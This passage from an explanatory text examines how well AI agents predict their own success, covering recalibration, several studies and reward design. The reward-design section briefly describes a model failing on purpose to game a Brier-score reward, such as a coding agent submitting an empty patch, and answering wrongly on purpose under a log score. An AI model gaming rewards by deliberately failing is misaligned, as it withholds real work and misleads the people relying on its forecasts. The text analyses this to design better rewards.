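A slope below 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and one above 1 makes them more extreme. With $a=0.774$ and $b=-1.70$, the forecasts in the example become 0.5 and 0.2. A negative slope reverses the order of the forecasts, which would suit an agent that solves tasks more often when it gives them a lower chance of success.

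Isotonic regression, the method behind the CORP decomposition, can also correct new forecasts. The operator keeps the fitted values and looks up each new forecast among them. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data. In the six-task CORP example, it would change a new forecast of 0.5 to 0 because of a single failure.

A simple recalibration map needs few past cases. If the operator has $n$ past tasks at each of the two forecast values and replaces each forecast with the success rate observed at that value, the expected Brier score on new tasks is $0.205(1+1/n)$. This expected score is 0.226 with ten past tasks at each value and 0.207 with a hundred, compared with 0.365 before correction.

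### Why the ranking stays the same

A strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves how the forecasts for successes rank against the forecasts for failures. Shifting the log-odds by a constant is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling with a positive slope.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it merges different forecasts into one. In the six-task example, it raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, although the agent is no better at telling the tasks apart. AUROC rises because the regression merges forecasts that were in the wrong order, using the outcomes they were meant to predict.

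In Kaddour and colleagues' study of coding agents, a logistic curve almost perfectly corrected the overall level of the probabilities in GPT's reviews, but no strictly increasing curve can change their AUROC of 0.58. An employer using the corrected probabilities would know that about a third of the patches work but have little idea which ones.

### When a correction stops working

A correction is specific to the agent and the mix of tasks it was fitted to. Suppose the agent in the worked example gets easier tasks and solves 70% of them instead of 35%, but still forecasts 0.9 for five in seven of the tasks it solves and five in thirteen of those it fails. It now solves 81% of the tasks with a forecast of 0.9 and 52% of those with a forecast of 0.6. The raw forecasts are now nearly right, with a REL of 0.007, but the old correction still changes them to 0.5 and 0.2, which raises REL to 0.099.

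An operator who knows the new success rate can repair the correction by multiplying the odds of each old corrected forecast by the factor by which the odds of success have changed. Those odds have risen from 0.35/0.65 to 0.70/0.30, a factor of 4.33, so a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.81 and a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.52, as required.

Adjusting the old map for a new success rate works only if the agent's forecasts before successes and before failures keep the same distributions. A new version of the agent may assign probabilities differently. If it has become calibrated, the old map wrongly lowers a correct 60% forecast to 20%. An adjustment based on the success rate alone can't fix this, so the operator needs a new record of forecasts and outcomes.

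### Forecasting success with and without a search

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) directly tests recalibration with agents that answer questions using web search. At a saved point in its work, the agent can either answer from what it has or search further before answering. A forecaster reads the history up to that point and estimates the probability of a correct answer under each option. In the main experiment, DeepSeek models produced both the answers and the forecasts, so the task is close to self-prediction.

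Let $q_T$ be the forecast for answering now, $q_S$ the forecast for searching, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ the true probabilities. The level is the average of the two forecasts, $\ell=(q_T+q_S)/2$, and the gain is their difference, $f=q_S-q_T$. The true level $\ell^*$ and the true gain $\Delta$ are the same quantities computed from $p_T$ and $p_S$. For any two errors, the average of their squares equals the square of their average plus a quarter of their squared difference. The expected Brier score, averaged over the two options, is therefore

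$$(\ell-\ell^*)^2+\tfrac14(f-\Delta)^2+V$$

where $V$ is the irreducible part. Suppose a forecaster says 60% without a search and 80% with one, and the truth is 50% in both cases. The level is 20 points too high, which costs 0.04. The forecast gain of 20 points is entirely wrong, which costs 0.01.

Ning and colleagues ran each option four times on 120 questions and fitted an affine correction to the success rates. Each corrected probability is a constant plus a weighted sum of both raw forecasts, limited to the range from 0 to 1. They then applied the correction, without refitting it, to 1,632 new questions with a different search engine.

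| Forecast | Brier score | Squared error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.2374 | 0.0772 |
| Past success rate of each option | 0.2145 | 0.0460 |
| Past success rate by type of question | 0.1836 | 0.0454 |
| Corrected | 0.1797 | 0.0459 |

The correction lowered the Brier score of the raw forecasts by 0.0577, or 24%. The paper's headline figure of 16.2% compares the corrected forecasts with the past success rates instead. The squared error of the gain fell by 0.0313, and a quarter of that, 0.0078, counts toward the improvement in the Brier score. The remaining 0.0499, or 86% of the improvement, came from a better level.

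The raw forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast for each option, so miscalibration dominated in the sense of making the forecasts worse than that baseline. It probably didn't account for most of the score, since the correction removed only a quarter of it, though a correction fitted with the same search engine might have removed more.

The evidence on self-knowledge is clearer for the gain from searching. Ning and colleagues used repeated runs to remove chance from the error in the predicted gains, so the error left after correcting the forecasts comes from failing to tell questions apart. The correction removed 0.0313 and left 0.0459, so this poor discrimination was the larger error. The remaining error almost exactly equals the variance of the true gains, which means the corrected forecasts were no better than assuming that a search helps equally on every question. The true gains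 had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, and none of the estimators fitted to past runs explained even 2% of their variance. Training new estimators on up to 1,100 questions with the same agent and search engine didn't help much either.

Even the improvement in level depended little on knowledge of particular questions. Using the average success rate for each type of question, which requires no forecast from a model, scored nearly as well as the corrected forecasts, and the difference could be due to chance. On one type, where the agent was right more than 95% of the time, the corrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.058, worse than the 0.039 from using the type's average.

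An agent deciding whether to search needs to know how much searching would improve its accuracy. In a separate test on 400 questions, searching raised accuracy from 69% to 74% but used about six times as many tokens. With a penalty of half a percentage point of accuracy per thousand tokens, using the corrected forecasts to decide when to search scored 1.5 points lower than always searching.

### Why pretraining may give calibration

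Trained models are still miscalibrated, which is odd if most of the error comes from probabilities that are too high or too low overall, since a short record of outcomes can correct that. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the first stage of training does not leave this error in place.

Sampling can be used to measure a model's confidence. The model answers the same question many times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If the model is calibrated, then among questions with a 70% share, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

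Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by minimizing a logarithmic loss on each token. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on a class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by moving some probability to other answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes every adjustment that is easy to learn. This one is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They prove weaker versions of these last two steps and report experiments that support the whole argument.

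The theory also predicts that calibration should fail after reinforcement learning, which replaces the logarithmic loss with a reward. If only correct answers earn a reward and "Paris" has a 70% chance of being right, the model does best by answering "Paris" every time, so its sampled confidence rises to 100%. Calibration should also fail with chain-of-thought reasoning, because the model can't foresee its conclusion before it has reasoned, so the adjustment is no longer easy to learn.

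Experiments on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters matched these predictions. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Models with later instruction training were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. This may explain why Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in 2022, mostly in models without chat training. The theory concerns the spread of a model's answers and does not cover the percentage a model writes when asked for one.

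### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Since later training can break calibration, a developer could change its reward. A reward for the Brier score alone would let the model fail on purpose and forecast 0%, like the coding agent that submits an empty patch. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for correctness. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

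$$y-(c-y)^2$$

For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence is $p$, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score lacks this property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would, on average, earn 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 for its uncertainty, while an answer sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

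Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence, so it was judging an answer it had already given. The last two columns give averages over six other question sets.

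| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Brier score elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
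| Combined reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A model that always said "100%" would get the scores in the top row. Its REL would be 0.37², or 0.137, and its resolution would be zero. Perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score to UNC, which is 0.233. Training with the combined reward lowered the score to 0.21, slightly further than recalibration could have. Of the total fall of 0.16, about 0.135 came from better calibration and about 0.025 from better resolution.

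The token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness ranked its answers at least as well as the confidence trained with the new reward did, but they were far too high. A correction fitted on past answers could make them useful without retraining the model.

The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to judge the first model's answers. It did almost as well as the combined reward on HotpotQA and better on mathematics, where its Brier score was 0.15 against 0.17. The trained confidence therefore seems to rest on little that a separate model couldn't learn.

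Asking for an analysis of uncertainty had a much smaller effect than the new reward. The Brier score was 0.35 with only the analysis and 0.23 with only the new reward.

Calibration transferred only partly to other tasks. A model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that task but 0.21 on the others. A model trained on mathematics with the combined reward had a Brier score of 0.28 on other subjects, which is worse than the 0.25 that results from predicting 50% every time.

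### Does the choice of scoring rule matter?

Every strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but the choice of rule may still affect training. GRPO, the method Hathidara used, reinforces a forecast according to how far its score beats its group's average, and that margin depends on how heavily the rule penalizes each error.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five strictly proper scores by training the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and testing it on 965 others. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which built the questions with its proprietary software.

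Before training, the Brier score was 0.186, better than the 0.204 from always forecasting the base rate. Training lowered it to between 0.165 and 0.173, depending on the reward. ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic reward and 0.057 with the Brier reward. AUROC rose from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751.

The Brier reward had the best AUROC, but this advantage disappeared when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training. Over three runs, the logarithmic and Brier rewards had the same average AUROC and nearly the same Brier score. They still differed in the kind of error. In the model of bias, information and noise from Satopää and colleagues, the Brier reward added more information, while the logarithmic reward removed more bias and noise. Reduced bias was the largest estimated source of improvement for all five rules, though only barely for one.

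This is limited evidence about self-prediction, because the forecasts couldn't influence the news and the share of events that happened didn't depend on how well the model was doing. An agent learning to predict its own success is predicting a rate that its training may be changing. The news questions also came with summaries of relevant articles, while an agent isn't given a summary of its own weaknesses. The finding that using a proper score matters more than which one is used probably still applies to self-prediction. Hathidara's comparison of six rewards for a shopping agent, where AUROC also varied little, is consistent with this.

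### What models learn when they learn to predict themselves

Good scores after training don't show what the model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option, and trained a copy of the model to predict that number before answering. The copy's prediction came from a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, rather than from a percentage in its reply.

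Before training, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on topics held out of training. After training, a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the increase may come from using a probe instead of stated estimates.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the answers, meaning how strongly the model's probability concentrates on one option. For $M$ options with probabilities $r_1,\dots,r_M$, consistency is

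$$1+\frac{\sum_j r_j\ln r_j}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 if the model is equally likely to pick each option and 1 if it always picks the same one. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when the questions came from science or medicine. Across all the data, predictions resembled consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

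Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy for a competent model, which is usually right when it always gives the same answer. But a model that gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A model can repeat a false claim it learned from its training text as consistently as a true one, so a forecast based on consistency can't distinguish them. On the medical questions, Qwen's predictions never fell below 25%, the rate of random guessing, although its accuracy was far lower on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option.

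Calibration can still be perfect. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each of 100 questions, and 80 of those answers are right. If it gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, its REL is zero but its Brier score is 0.16, all of it grouping loss. Training has removed the miscalibration, and the remaining error comes from the model's inability to recognize its confident mistakes.

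Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy near the training data to what an outside observer knows after seeing how well the model does on certain topics. This is consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that their trained classifier lost its calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question. Most of the models here had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and all answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason may behave differently.

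### Training that changes the agent

Yax and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy to make the predictions, but the copy could no longer answer questions. If a developer wants one model to both answer and predict, the training may change the behaviour the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar encountered this problem when they trained models on the models' own behaviour.

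In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. They labelled each problem by having the untrained model attempt it five times. After training, they retested each model and compared its decisions with its current abilities.

After finetuning on the bare labels, the simplest method, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. In one case that Yang and colleagues followed through training, the model's decisions increasingly matched the problems it could previously solve, while its real ability declined. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct decision, kept about 100% of the original performance in both subjects and produced the best decisions in most comparisons.

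A trained model can judge its overall success rate accurately and still choose the wrong problems to attempt. After finetuning on explanations written by a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its decisions were right, so it would have done better by attempting every problem. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

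Ordinary training can also make self-predictions look better by making the agent more successful. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model write an answer and then, before it was marked, predict whether it would pass. Early in training on science questions, the prediction was wrong in about 70% of attempts, mostly because the model expected success and failed. Standard training that ignored the predictions reduced the share of wrong predictions to 35%. Giving double weight to attempts with a wrong prediction reduced it to 21%, with similar task accuracy.

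Zhang and colleagues call the share of wrong predictions the miscalibration rate. For yes-or-no forecasts, this share equals the full Brier score, so it includes poor discrimination as well as miscalibration. The direction of the errors depended on the task. In a task with several turns of conversation, the agents' most common error was to predict failure when they went on to succeed.

Yang and colleagues report that their trained decisions also transferred to subjects and datasets outside the training data. However, deciding whether to solve or delegate a problem only requires the model to place it on the right side of a threshold, so these decisions can transfer even where stated probabilities would be very inaccurate.
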